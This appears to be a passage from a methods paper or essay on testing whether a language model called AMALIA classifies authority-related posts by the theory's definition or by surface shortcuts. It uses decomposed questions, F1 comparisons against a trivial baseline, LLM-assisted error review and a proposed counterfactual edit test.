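AMALIA first classified each post in a single step. Pita then had it answer separate yes-or-no questions taken from the definition and combined the answers by a fixed rule:

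authority = (*D* and (*A*₁ or *A*₂)) or *A*₃.

*D* means that the post refers to an authority or the social order, *A*₁ that it takes a stance on obedience or order, *A*₂ that it judges a power-holder's conduct or fitness, and *A*₃ that it defends or rejects hierarchy, tradition or order as values. Pita reasons that if the model's single-step answers are based on the definition, the combined answers should agree with the human readers about as well as the single-step answers do.

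Agreement is measured below by

*F*₁ = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

which is 1 when the model marks exactly the posts that the readers marked.

| Model and language of instructions | Single step | Combined answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMALIA, Portuguese | 0.711 | 0.359 | 0.352 |
| AMALIA, English | 0.654 | 0.186 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, English | 0.770 | 0.649 | 0.121 |
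| GPT-OSS-120B, English | 0.753 | 0.725 | 0.028 |

With Portuguese instructions, AMALIA came within six points of much larger models in the single-step test, but its score fell by half when it had to work through the definition. The gap between its two scores was about the same, 0.358, on the 448 posts that Pita set aside for the main test. GPT-OSS had almost no gap on the same posts, so the translation is unlikely to be the main cause.

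The single-step agreement is also less impressive than it looks. The human readers judged that half of the 748 posts express authority, so a program that answered "yes" every time would have 374 hits, 374 false alarms and no misses, giving it an *F*₁ of 0.667. AMALIA scored lower than that with English instructions.

Pita concludes that about half of AMALIA's performance cannot be attributed to the theory and probably comes from shortcuts, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. AMALIA might classify posts on appropriate grounds but answer the separate questions badly, just as a person can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to answer questions about the rule it breaks. It answered "yes" to *D* for only 18% of the 448 posts, which suggests it had trouble with even the simplest question.

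AMALIA's mistakes are better evidence of shortcuts. It wrongly marked 46 posts that every human reader had rejected. A review attributed 36 of these errors to surface features, such as general moral outrage or the mere presence of an authority figure. But the reviewers were copies of another language model, Claude Fable 5, instructed to read either charitably or sceptically. They agreed on 63% of the posts, and a third copy settled the rest. Where the first two agreed, they attributed 88% of the errors to surface features.

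A researcher can test this more directly by changing the specimen, which here is the text of a post. She could take an angry post about a president's fitness for office and redirect the anger at the weather, keeping the president's name and the strong language. A model that applies the definition should change its answer from "yes" to "no", while one that reacts to outrage near a powerful person's name should keep answering "yes". The two models could agree with human readers equally well on ordinary posts, because people who are angry and mention a president are often angry at the president.
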